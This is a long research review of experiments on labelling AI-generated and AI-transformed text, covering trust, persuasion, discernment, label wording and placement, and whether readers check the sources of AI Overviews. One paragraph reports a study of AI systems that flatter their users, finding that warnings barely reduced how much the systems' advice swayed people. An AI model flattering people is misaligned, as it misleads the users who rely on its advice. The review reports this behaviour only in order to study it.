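A label can make a text less persuasive only if the text persuades people without one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested messages that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in favour of four policies on which few Americans have firm views, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers corrected any factual errors in the messages. Each of the 1,601 participants rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message about it. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the message and others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing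 about its origin.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Participants who saw the AI label changed their opinion by almost the same amount as those who saw no label (a difference of 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval -1.73 to 1.96). The label is therefore unlikely to have reduced the messages' effect by a fifth or more. Nearly 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

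The comparison with no label is slightly harder to interpret, because 31% of people who saw no label guessed that AI had written the message. Compared with the human label, the AI label reduced persuasion by 1.04 points, or by 1.82 points after the researchers excluded people who didn't believe the label. Neither difference was significant, though the second came close (p = 0.063). Among older participants, the AI label reduced persuasion significantly compared with the human label, by 3.13 points.

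Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, unlike the two studies of news. They called the AI an "expert", which may have offset some of the usual doubt. Their results apply only to messages without known errors. Readers lose nothing by remaining persuaded by an accurate text, so it would be more important to test whether a label makes a misleading text less persuasive.

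Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt also found no detectable effect of their label on support for basic income. This evidence is weaker because everyone in their experiment read an article, so it's unclear whether the article changed anyone's mind.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar split between trust and influence for AI systems that flatter their users. Explicit warnings about the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the system but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. A basic notice that they were using AI didn't significantly change their opinion of the system.

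### Discernment

Altay and Gilardi's first experiment included false headlines, so it gives some evidence on discernment. Without labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. The AI label lowered both ratings by similar amounts, so the gap stayed about the same, as with label A in the invented example.

Another group saw the label "False" on all the false headlines, and this label worked like label B. It lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines by 0.58 points and didn't significantly change ratings of the true ones, so the gap between the two would have widened to about 1.9 points. But someone has to check each text before applying such a label, and a platform that knew which of its summaries were wrong would do better to correct them.

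In an experiment with 433 people in China, an AI label made participants worse at telling accurate science posts from false ones. GPT-4 wrote eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. Four were accurate posts rewritten from fact-checkers' articles, and four were false posts based on the rumours in those articles. Participants rated the credibility of all eight from 1 to 5. A random selection of the posts had a red notice at the top warning that the text "was detected as being generated by AI".

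The one-line notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by 0.21 points and raised that of the false ones. The reported coefficient of -0.922 is probably the difference between these two effects. If so, the credibility of the false posts rose by about 0.71 points, and discernment, the gap in credibility between accurate and false posts, fell by 0.92 points. This is a surprisingly large effect for such a short notice. The increase alone is more than four times the drop that Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found on a scale of the same length.

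The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable, but also as cold, which makes careful explanations less believable. They didn't measure either belief. The notice may also have simply made people less sure of their own judgement, moving ratings towards the middle of the scale. That would lower ratings for accurate posts and raise them for false ones. With only eight posts, the result could also depend on the particular examples. The result is a good reason to test labels on false text before introducing them, but it's too early to assume that labels generally make false text more believable.

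In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), readers treated a plain AI notice as a sign of risk, not as help in judging the text. Their discernment was better with indicators of where the text's information came from than with a plain notice or no notice.

### Trust in people who disclose AI use

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who consistently placed less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI than in those that didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the figures. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology, but it didn't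 disappear.

The effect also persisted when people said that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed the result. Altay and Gilardi found that the label did no significant harm when readers thought AI had only improved the style, but the two results may be compatible because they concern different outcomes. Better grammar doesn't make a news story less true, so readers have little reason to doubt a headline that AI only polished. They may still think less of someone for giving AI work that they expected that person to do.

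Schilke and Reimann's explanation supports this. They attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, because people see AI use as improper for the role. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, people who learned of AI use saw less typicality, commitment and authenticity, and these perceptions lowered their trust. Such concerns apply more to a professional who posts an AI-polished update on LinkedIn than to an AI Overview, because nobody expects a person to have written the overview.

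People and organisations lose more trust when their AI use is exposed than when they disclose it. Schilke and Reimann report this effect when a third party exposes the AI use. Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found the same with 1,500 US adults and four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health authority. Some participants saw a notice on each post that AI had edited or generated it. Others saw no notice, but read afterwards that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for such posts and decided not to disclose it. The second group rated the CDC 0.50 points less trustworthy on a 7-point scale than the first.

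The early notices also lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points on a 7-point scale, although the CDC's posts were not AI-made as far as the researchers knew. People who saw the notices answered slightly fewer questions about the posts correctly. Long and colleagues describe this as learning 17% less, but their coefficient corresponds to a 17% reduction in the odds of a correct answer. Participants got about 79% of the answers right on average, so the drop was roughly three percentage points, or a quarter of a question out of eight.

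### Effects on other texts

A label can also change how people read the texts around it. In the Airbnb research mentioned earlier, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019, *AI-Mediated Communication*) had people rate how trustworthy hosts seemed from human-written profiles. In one experiment, some participants believed the hosts had written all ten profiles, and others believed AI had written them all. Average trust was 66.64 out of 100 in both groups.

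A later experiment with 208 participants used profiles that earlier readers had found either human-sounding or AI-sounding. This time the researchers told most participants that hosts had written some profiles and AI had written the others. The averages below come from their statistical model.

| What participants believed and saw | Human-sounding profiles | AI-sounding profiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
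| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 | +1.8 |
| Mixed set, no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | -1.3 |
| Mixed set, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 | -2.5 |
| Mixed set, asked to guess the origin | 69.4 | 66.2 | -3.2 |

AI-sounding profiles did slightly better than the others when participants thought humans had written all the profiles, and worse when they thought AI had written some of them. Jakesch and colleagues call this the replicant effect. The experiment was too small to show reliably whether the effect was stronger with labels than with suspicion alone. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) notes that other researchers have found the effect in chats, online dating and email.

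Participants rarely complained that AI profiles were inaccurate. They more often said that the profiles lacked emotion or authenticity. Some resented the host, including one who wondered "what else they'll be lazy about".

Most social media feeds mix AI-written and human-written posts, so the unlabelled group is especially relevant to a platform deciding whether to label. Once people know that AI writes some of what they see, leaving out labels doesn't prevent suspicion. Readers suspect whoever sounds like AI, including people who wrote their own text, as all of these hosts had. Since readers are poor at telling who wrote what, many of the people they suspect won't have used AI.

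Labelling some texts might also increase belief in texts without labels. Altay and Gilardi cite research by Pennycook and colleagues on the implied truth effect, in which "False" labels on some false headlines made people more likely to believe other false headlines that had no label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy, so it may not be only because readers assume someone has checked the unlabelled headlines too.

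Similarly, AI labels might lead readers to take unlabelled text for human writing and trust it more. This could be a particular problem for rewrites, because a platform can label its own summaries but can't reliably identify every post that someone has rewritten with a chatbot.

Altay and Gilardi tested for such an effect and found none, even when they left half of ChatGPT's headlines unlabelled. In their second experiment, unlabelled headlines scored only 0.04 points higher when other headlines had labels (95% confidence interval -0.04 to 0.11). Perhaps participants already assumed that humans write headlines, so a missing label gave them no new information. The effect could grow if readers come to expect AI in most of what they read, because a missing label would then be more informative.

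Research on images raises some concern about labelling. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims those images illustrated. But participants also became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

### How far the results apply to transformed text

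Only some of these experiments used transformed text, and their notices usually described it as generated.

| Experiment | Text | What participants read about AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | ChatGPT headlines based on full articles, and the human originals | AI generated it |
| Experiment in China | GPT-4 rewrites of fact-checks, and GPT-4 posts based on rumours | AI generated it |
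| Gallegos and colleagues | GPT-4o messages supporting a policy | An expert AI model generated it |
| Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt | A news-style article | ChatGPT generated it |
| Long and colleagues | Real CDC posts | AI edited it, or AI generated it |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Human-written profiles | AI generated it from the host's details |
| Schilke and Reimann | Varied work, including grading and design | Varied, including proofreading only |

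Most of these experiments kept the text the same and changed only what people believed about it, so their results should apply to transformed text when a label gives readers a similar belief. A summary labelled "AI-generated" would probably seem slightly less accurate, by about as much as ChatGPT's headlines did, which were themselves very short summaries. A post marked as a translation might not, because few readers would think that software had made up the message. But readers don't always make such distinctions, and in the CDC experiment the label "edited" did no better than "generated".

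The results on discernment are harder to apply to summaries and translations. As in the experiments on format, readers could sometimes spot the false texts from general knowledge, which rarely helps them notice an omission in a summary or a fluent mistranslation. The museum experiment on translation is more relevant, because most visitors missed the fluent errors even though they knew software had translated the messages.

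### Arguments for and against labelling

One argument for labelling, that readers have a right to know how a text was produced, doesn't depend on these experiments. Many readers seem to agree with it. When Altay and Gilardi's participants rated the need to label a headline on a 7-point scale, the average was 5.77 if AI wrote the whole article. They also favoured labels for most lesser uses, with an average of 5.09. The lesser uses they were asked about included shortening an article and improving its style.

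Critics can reply that a label hasn't informed people if it makes them imagine full automation. Labels on ChatGPT's headlines are a clear example. That is a reason to state on the label what the AI did. Leaving the label out would give readers a different false belief, that the author or publisher chose the words.

Labels also help with accountability. Readers of Siddaramaiah's translated post needed to know that the words were Meta's, not his, just as readers of a headline rewritten by Google need to know that the publisher didn't write it. A label won't always lead readers to blame the right party, as the translated conversations showed, but without one they may have no reason to consider that the software might be at fault.

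Accountability is a weaker argument for labelling when authors use AI to rewrite their own posts. They can read the result and remain responsible for it, and a label might even help them blame the software for mistakes.

There is little evidence so far that labels prompt readers to check the text, another effect their supporters hope for. Long and colleagues found that AI notices made no significant difference to how often participants clicked a link for more information after each post. Few people clicked at all, so the estimate is very imprecise and compatible with anything from a halving to a doubling of the odds of clicking. The link also led to further information rather than to an original text. Still, it would be unwise to introduce a label on the assumption that it will make people check more.

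The main argument against labelling is that it makes readers doubt accurate text. If a label lowers belief in accurate and inaccurate text equally, its overall effect depends on how common each is. In the audit of AI Overviews described earlier, the cited pages contradicted or did not address about 11% of the claims. Such a label would therefore make readers slightly more doubtful of about eight supported claims for every unsupported one.

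That ratio isn't enough to decide whether to label, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. Someone who doubts a correct message about a child's allergy will probably ask again, but someone who believes a wrong one may put the child in danger. The penalty from labelling is also small, and some of it may be deserved. Readers judged ChatGPT's headlines more accurate than the originals when the headlines were unlabelled, and the label removed that difference.

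Labelling can also put honest people at a disadvantage. If disclosing AI use reduces trust, those who hide it benefit until they are found out, and a rule that relies on authors to disclose will mostly affect the conscientious. Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so making it compulsory wouldn't remove the penalty. An enforceable rule would spread the penalty more fairly, but AI rewrites are hard to detect. Schilke and Reimann nevertheless suggest in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that disclosure may be the better policy, because being exposed reduces trust even more.

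This objection is much weaker when a platform transforms the text itself. Google, Amazon and X know which summaries and translations their software produced, so they can label them without having to detect AI text or rely on anyone's honesty. If the label makes clear that the platform made the change, it also doesn't suggest that the original author cut corners. The case for labelling these summaries and translations is therefore strong, even though a label probably won't make readers much better at spotting errors. A compulsory label is much harder to justify for light rewriting at the author's request, because it helps readers less and does more harm to honest authors.

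## Choosing the wording, detail and position of a label

A publisher or platform that labels its AI summaries must choose what the label says, how much it explains and where it appears. The wording that best protects trust may not be the most accurate, and readers may ask for a detailed label and then not read it.

### Wording

Merle, Schneider and Krueger compared three wordings for an AI label in *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026). They showed 415 US adults a short story about a fashion trend, laid out as either a Reuters article or a company's blog post. The label next to the headline was "AI-influenced", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated". Participants rated how believable, accurate and authentic the story was on a 7-point scale. The average rating was 5.03 with "AI-influenced", 4.41 with "AI-assisted" and 3.85 with "AI-generated". The label made no significant difference to how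 credible they found Reuters or the blog. According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure on Perception of News*, the researchers were surprised that readers' knowledge of AI didn't matter more.

The gap of 1.18 points between the best and worst terms is much larger than most of the labelling effects described so far. One reason may be that a footnote explained the terms, which gave participants more information than the label alone. The researchers also excluded 53 people who couldn't correctly recall which label they had seen. Because every version had a label, the experiment can't show whether "AI-influenced" reduces a publisher's credibility compared with no label.

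The story was essentially the same under each label, so a publisher could apparently gain more than a point of credibility by picking the vaguest term. Merle and colleagues consider "AI-influenced" the best choice for keeping credibility, but say the wording should accurately reflect what AI did. "AI-influenced" would be misleading on a summary written entirely by AI.

"AI-generated" is more accurate but doesn't indicate that the text comes from an existing article. "Summarised by AI" and "translated by AI" name the task and imply that there is an original to consult. Merle and colleagues didn't test wording like this.

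The nearest evidence comes from *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, which reports two experiments by Trusting News, an organisation that helps newsrooms earn their audiences' trust, and the researcher Benjamin Toff. In one, with 2,008 Americans, disclosing that AI had helped to translate a story made almost no difference to trust in the news organisation, and disclosing an AI-assisted summary lowered trust slightly but not significantly. In the other, with 3,995 Americans, trust fell by a small but significant amount when the notice mentioned AI transcription of interviews or AI analysis of documents.

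Concluding that readers mind summaries less than transcription would be risky, because the experiment on summaries and translations named real news outlets and linked to their AI policies, while the other used an invented outlet. *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* (Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, 2026) compared disclosures of different tasks in one experiment with 683 participants. Every disclosure made news seem less trustworthy, though by varying amounts. Naming the task may therefore reduce the loss of trust, but probably doesn't eliminate it.

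Words that imply deception don't suit ordinary summaries. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes research by Epstein and colleagues in which people reliably connected "AI-generated" with content made by AI, but took "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Labelling a routine translation "AI-manipulated" would therefore suggest dishonesty.

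Designers also choose a label's tone, icon and colour. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten complete label designs on 911 people. Each person saw imitation social media posts containing four real images and four made or altered with AI. Ten groups each saw a different label on all eight images, and another group saw no labels. The labels made people more likely to believe that AI was involved, but didn't significantly change whether they would like, share or comment on the posts.

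People trusted some label designs more than others, but the designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a particular word or colour. The labels were also wrong for half of the images, which may have affected how much people trusted them.

### Detail

Most readers say they want an explanation of how AI was used. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon surveyed 1,483 Americans, and more than 80% wanted news organisations to disclose when they had used AI. Of those, 78% wanted a note describing how.

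These participants read an article that AI had written from other outlets' reports, which makes it transformed content. A label disclosing this lowered average trust in the news organisation from 5.9 to 5.5 on a 0 to 10 scale, but it had little effect when the article ended with a list of links to those reports.

A list of sources is therefore a promising detail to add, particularly to a summary, which always has a source. But the researchers measured trust, not whether anyone opened the links, and they didn't compare accurate articles with inaccurate ones. Readers may find a list reassuring without using it, even when the summary is faulty.

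In its larger experiment, Trusting News tested labels with increasing amounts of detail. The shortest disclosed only that AI had been involved. Longer labels added how it was used, then a mention of human review, and finally the reason for using AI. Confidence in the news organisation rose as labels became more detailed, but it was highest with no label or with a label stating that no AI was involved. The added detail therefore restored only part of the confidence lost through disclosure, largely among people who already trusted news.

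Trusting News also asked ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland to put notices on real stories and invite readers to respond. Of the readers who responded, 42% said the notice made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said it made them more likely to. People with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to respond, so the experiments are a better guide to how readers in general react.

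Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found that detailed labels could reduce trust. They had ChatGPT rewrite articles from outlets such as the BBC and CNN, sometimes lightly and sometimes into a new article. Forty people at a research institute took part, and the researchers analysed data from 34. Everyone read four articles without labels, then eight with either one-line or detailed labels. One of the short labels read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed labels listed what AI had done, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

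| | No label | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| How often readers checked the source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| How often readers would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust fell significantly only for lifestyle articles with detailed labels. Willingness to subscribe fell overall, but not quite significantly. The drop was significant when the detailed label disclosed that AI had written most of the article.

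The figures on source-checking are especially relevant to reliance because they record what readers did. After each article, participants could spend a token to see the original article's headline and outlet. Both kinds of label seem to have made them do this more often. But the unlabelled articles always came first, and participants believed that their tokens were limited, so some of the increase may have come from people saving tokens for the end. Eight participants said they had spent one because they had reached the last article.

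The comparison between one-line and detailed labels avoids this problem, because the two groups read their labelled articles at the same stage. The groups checked at similar rates (42% and 46%). Also, more participants said they checked because of interest in the topic than because of trust. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that labels make people check.

Trusting News and Prajod and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about how a label's detail affects trust. The Trusting News experiment deserves more weight because it was over a hundred times larger. The two studies also added different details to their labels. For lightly edited articles, Prajod and colleagues' short label mentioned only "an extra layer" of editing, while their detailed one listed structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers of the detailed label may have trusted the articles less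 because they learned that AI had done more. A description of human checks alone might have reassured them, but the researchers didn't test that.

Despite these results, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed label. Most of the others preferred a one-line label, and many of them suggested a short label that readers could expand. Such preferences are a poor guide to a label's effects. In *Unspectacular Feed*, 15 viewers examined posts with detailed records of how people had used AI to make the images, and viewers who approved of a disclosure didn't necessarily trust what the image showed.

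A diagram can show AI's role more clearly than a sentence, but can also distort that role. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, showed 32 readers four ways to present the human and AI shares of the work on an article. Plain text was the least effective at conveying how people and AI had worked together, and a chatbot that answered questions offered the most depth. Two timelines gave a clearer overview of the steps. But the timeline organised by role made AI's contribution seem larger in articles that were mostly human work, and the one organised by task made mostly AI articles seem more human.

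This could easily go wrong with a summary. If a timeline showed a reporter researching, writing and editing an article before AI summarised it, three of the four steps would be human. A reader might conclude that the summary was mostly human work, even though AI wrote all of it.

### Position and noticing

Some people miss labels even in experiments. Prajod and colleagues told participants to read the notice at the top of each article first, but six of the 40 later said they hadn't noticed or read it in at least one session. The researchers excluded these six, so the results describe only people who saw the labels.

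Trusting News varied the label's position in its experiment on summaries and translations. More than 80% of participants said they noticed a label at the bottom of the article or in the sidebar. When the label appeared only if they hovered over part of the page, 44% said they noticed it, and 26% did on the translated story. Participants were reading the story for a survey, so the rates on an ordinary news site are probably lower. In the other experiment, people noticed longer labels more often than short ones.

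People read a label at the bottom last, if they get that far. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, an AI byline at the start of a story had no significant effect on its credibility. Revealing AI use only after concealing it lowered the credibility of both the story and its source. Readers who had assumed that a person wrote an article might react similarly to a label at the end, even though such a label isn't concealment.

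Summaries let people stop reading early. If the summary is at the top of the page and the notice is below the article, the people who rely most on the summary are the least likely to see the notice. The notice should therefore be placed directly beside the summary, which also makes it clear which text the notice describes.

Sometimes the label is missing, as with the AI Overviews that lost theirs. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads received a label, although every upload carried standard technical signals of AI origin. Even a platform that labels only its own summaries needs to check that the label appears on every device.

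Two eye-tracking experiments suggest that short labels hold people's attention better than long ones. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with 60 high school students in Henan, China, in June 2025. The students viewed social media replies by AI bots and news posts with AI images. One group saw no labels, another saw short ones such as "Image is AI-generated", and a third saw longer ones with a description of the technology and, for images, advice to be cautious.

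Students looked at the news posts for an average of 2.8 seconds with the short label, 2.5 without a label and 2.3 with the long one. They also looked at the short label for longer than the long one. However, the researchers seem to have divided the time spent looking at each label by its area, so a long label would score lower unless people looked at it for proportionally longer.

The short label lowered students' trust in the news posts but raised their trust in the bots, so a label's effect in one setting may not carry over to another. These labels also described a picture or an account, not the text of an article.

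*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) measured eye movements while people read news text, apparently with the same participants as in the researchers' study of trust. Readers' eyes rested on the page for about 19% longer with one-line labels than with detailed ones. The researchers suggest that a short label makes people wonder about AI's role without explaining it, so they examine the article more closely. This is plausible, but with only 30 people split between the two kinds of label, a few slow readers could have produced much of the difference. Neither eye-tracking experiment tested whether people who looked for longer found more mistakes.

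### Evidence from advertising that looks like news

Before AI, publishers faced a similar design problem with native advertising, which looks like the articles around it. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments in which Wojdynski and Evans tested how labels affect whether readers recognise these ads.

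In one experiment, 242 people read a page with a news story and an advertisement written as a story. The advertisement's label used wording such as "advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" or "presented by", and appeared at the top, middle or bottom. Only 17 people (7%) identified the story as advertising. Those who saw "advertising" or "sponsored" were seven times as likely to identify it as those who saw the vaguer terms. If equal numbers saw each wording, the rates were roughly 12% and 2%, so most readers did not recognize the advertisement even when the label was clear.

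In the other experiment, which used eye-tracking, 40% of readers looked at a label at the top of the page, 90% at one in the middle and 60% at one at the bottom. Wojdynski and Evans found that attention to the label accounted for the link between its position and whether people recognised the advertisement. But Netimperative reports that the label in the middle was in an outlined box, so the box may have attracted some of the attention.

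Only 17% of readers in the eye-tracking experiment recognised the advertisement, so most of those who looked at the label can't have drawn the right conclusion from it. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) point out that many people who notice "sponsored" don't know it means a company paid for the content. "AI-assisted" could fail in the same way, because a reader can see it and still not know whether AI corrected the spelling or wrote the text.

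The analogy with AI labels is reasonable for whether readers notice the label. In both cases, people have come to read the story, and only a few small words distinguish one kind of text from another. The familiar layout gives readers no reason to look for those words.

The comparison with advertising is much weaker for motive. An advertiser wants to sell something, so readers who recognise an advertisement know to doubt claims that flatter the product. Readers who learn that AI wrote a summary don't know whether it is too positive, too negative or missing something important, so they can only become warier of the whole text, which may be accurate. An advertiser may also benefit when readers overlook the label, but a newspaper usually gains little from hiding that AI summarised its own article.

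The distinction isn't absolute. Amazon sells the products its summaries describe, and Google may benefit if searchers stay on its page. Labels on native advertising and on AI content can also harm publishers in similar ways. Amazeen and Muddiman's *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?* found that native advertising worsened attitudes to the publisher, and in Toff and Simon's experiment AI labels reduced trust in the news organisation.

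### Three labels for the same summary

Suppose a newspaper puts an AI summary above a reporter's article about a council's plan to close a swimming pool. An editor has compared the summary with the article. The newspaper could use any of these labels:

| Label | Always visible | Visible after a click |
|---|---|---|
| One word | AI-generated | Nothing |
| One sentence | AI wrote this summary of our reporter's article. | Nothing |
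| Expandable | AI summary. How we made this | A language model wrote this summary from the article below. Our reporter wrote the article without AI. An editor compared the two before publication. |

The single-word label is the easiest to miss, judging by the Trusting News experiment. Many readers who notice it will probably think AI wrote the article too, because people tend to assume full automation and the label appears above the reporter's work. The label will probably lower perceived accuracy slightly, as labels did in Altay and Gilardi's experiments. The drop could be larger, because "AI-generated" did worst in the comparison of terms.

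The sentence is probably somewhat easier to notice, and it makes clear that a person wrote the article. It probably won't reduce trust much. In the Trusting News experiment, disclosing an AI summary didn't significantly reduce trust, and neither did one-line labels in Prajod and colleagues' study. The sentence might lead more readers to check the article, but the evidence for this is weak.

Most people will probably see only "AI summary" on the expandable label, so it should work much like a short label. Few participants clicked the links in the experiment on public health posts, and Trusting News found that people often missed notices they had to hover over. The mention of an editor will probably reassure those who do open the label, especially if they already trust news. Many of Prajod and colleagues' participants suggested this kind of label.

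It is probably best to keep the sentence visible and put the rest behind a click, so that people who never click still learn what AI did and that there is an original. But suppose the summary leaves out that the pool will stay open if the council finds a sponsor, and the editor missed this. None of the labels would help a reader discover the omission, and the assurance that an editor compared the two texts might even make readers less likely to look for it.

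## Giving readers a way to check the original

A reader of the swimming pool summary could learn about the possible sponsor by reading the article below it. But an original helps only readers who open it and can understand it.

### How often AI Overviews depart from their sources

The audit by Xu and colleagues gives the best idea of how often checking would expose a problem. The pages that Google cited did not support 11.0% of 98,020 claims. The researchers used a language model (xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning) to split 7,491 AI Overviews into single-fact claims. The same model then compared each claim with the text of all the cited pages the researchers had collected and gave it one of five labels.

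| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to the 11.0%, allowing for rounding. One "incorrect" claim was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when the cited pages described the mission looping around the Moon without entering orbit. One "omitted" claim was that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival, which none of the cited pages mentioned.

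"Omitted" is a confusing name for claims that are in the Overview but missing from the pages. An omitted claim may well be true. Xu and colleagues didn't check whether Overviews left out important points, so an Overview could have a clear source for every claim and still mislead, as the pool summary does.

Two people checked samples of the model's work. They found fault with 1.7% of the extracted claims, but the model had missed about a sixth of the facts in the Overviews. They agreed with 98 of the 100 labels they checked.

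A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. Live information also caused false alarms. For example, a weather page had often changed before the researchers saved it, so a correct temperature could count as unsupported. The true rate is therefore probably below 11%. It may also differ for everyday searches, because the researchers used trending queries, about half of them about sport.

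Even a low rate of unsupported claims affects many Overviews, since each contained 13 claims on average. Only 42% had support for every claim. Checking a whole Overview would be laborious, because the typical one cited eight pages. A reader can open the right page and see that it contradicts a claim, but she has to look through all the cited pages to confirm that none of them mentions a claim.

### Whether readers open the sources

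Few people seem to open even one cited source. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. When a page had an AI Overview, people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1% of visits. They clicked on a search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

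The 1% is approximate. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each Overview, and they collected the Overviews in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. Phones may also hide the sources until the user taps "Show more".

The difference between 8% and 15% could partly reflect the kind of question that triggers an Overview. It remained after the researchers accounted for the length and wording of searches, but only an experiment can show whether Overviews cause it. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran an experiment with 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension. For some of them, the extension removed Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap, while others saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in these two groups either noticed no change to the page in two weeks or weren't sure.

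| Searches that triggered an Overview | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The two groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, so the Overviews almost certainly caused the difference. In a later article with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) cites a second randomised experiment alongside theirs and puts the reduction at about 40%.

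The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page. When the Overview was lower down, people clicked about as often whether or not the extension had removed it. This fits the evidence on placement, but Google chooses the position, so searches with the Overview at the top may have differed from those with it lower down.

These figures give publishers good reason to worry, but lost clicks aren't evidence of misplaced trust. Someone who looks up a kick-off time and gets the right answer doesn't need to open another page. People whose Overviews had been removed had no summary to check, so their extra clicks were visits to find an answer. The gap between the groups therefore doesn't measure how much checking Overviews prevent.

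Clicks on an Overview's own sources are more relevant. Agarwal and Sen report that these made up about 8% of all clicks. If that share refers to searches with an Overview, there were roughly three such clicks per hundred of those searches, which is more than in the Pew data but still very few. Some of the readers who clicked were probably looking for more detail rather than mistakes.

Participants were about equally satisfied with Google and the quality of its information whether or not they saw Overviews. As with Google's AI headlines, satisfaction doesn't show that readers were well informed. Neither study measured misplaced trust, which would require identifying the faulty Overviews and checking whether people opened the sources more often for those.

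People's own accounts suggest more checking than the click data do. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people reported double-checking chatbots' answers to a moderate degree, averaging 3.41 on a scale with a midpoint of about 3. They most often looked for more information online, reviewed the chatbot's sources or checked what other internet users had said. They may have been thinking of important questions when they answered, whereas the click data cover every search.

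### When people check and still get it wrong

*The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment in which checking a chatbot's answers was easy and people had a small financial reason to do it. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answer already on the page, and three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. A button below the chatbot's answer opened Google's results for the question. Participants earned 10p for each question they answered correctly, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

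Participants still relied heavily on the chatbot. In the researchers' statistical model, their odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

Most people (87%) used at least one source of help at some point, although this includes those who only sent more messages to the same chatbot. People tended to check either every time or not at all, with 82 opening ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never opening one. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they looked elsewhere, but people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to do so. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened came from links the chatbot had supplied.

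Opening more ordinary websites didn't predict better answers either. This may be because the researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict. One question, for example, asked which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot wrongly answered French Guiana, which has more than any country but is a French territory. Someone who searched could easily have found pages that seemed to confirm the mistake. Checking a summary against the article it summarises should work better, because the reader knows which text to compare it with.

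The researchers suggest checking with another AI, but this may help less than they expect. People who consulted more AI tools overall were more accurate, but participants did no better on the questions for which they used other AI tools more than they usually did. People who consult several tools may therefore be more accurate for other reasons.

Links can increase trust even when readers don't check them. In the experiment on Google's AI answers described earlier, Li and Aral added references with links for one group. These participants trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them than people who saw the same answers without references. Some references were valid and others were broken or invented, but this made no detectable difference to trust.

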